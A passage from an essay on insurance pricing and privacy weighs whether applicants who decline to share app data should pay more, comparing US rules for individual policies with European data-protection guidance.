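The main objection is that accurate prices protect other customers. If people who decline the app pay less than they cost, other customers have to make up the difference, and a sharer on a low income might reasonably ask why they should pay it. This objection is strongest where non-sharers cost much more than average, and weaker for the drivers in Jin and Vasserman's study, where the difference was only about 3%. The $6,000 price is also accurate only on average, so a fit applicant who values privacy would pay for other people's poor health, just as sharers do under the base price.

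The American rules for individual policies spread this cost over everyone. All 100 customers pay $4,000, and the insurer breaks even. A rival can't attract the sharers by offering them a lower premium for their data, because every insurer in that market must follow the same rules. But some healthy people may decide not to buy insurance, which raises the price for the rest. European law probably lets the insurer offer sharers a discount while the applicant pays the ordinary price. But if the insurer covers the shortfall by raising the ordinary price to $5,000, the applicant pays $1,000 more for having declined, and the EDPB's examples don't establish whether that is a detriment.
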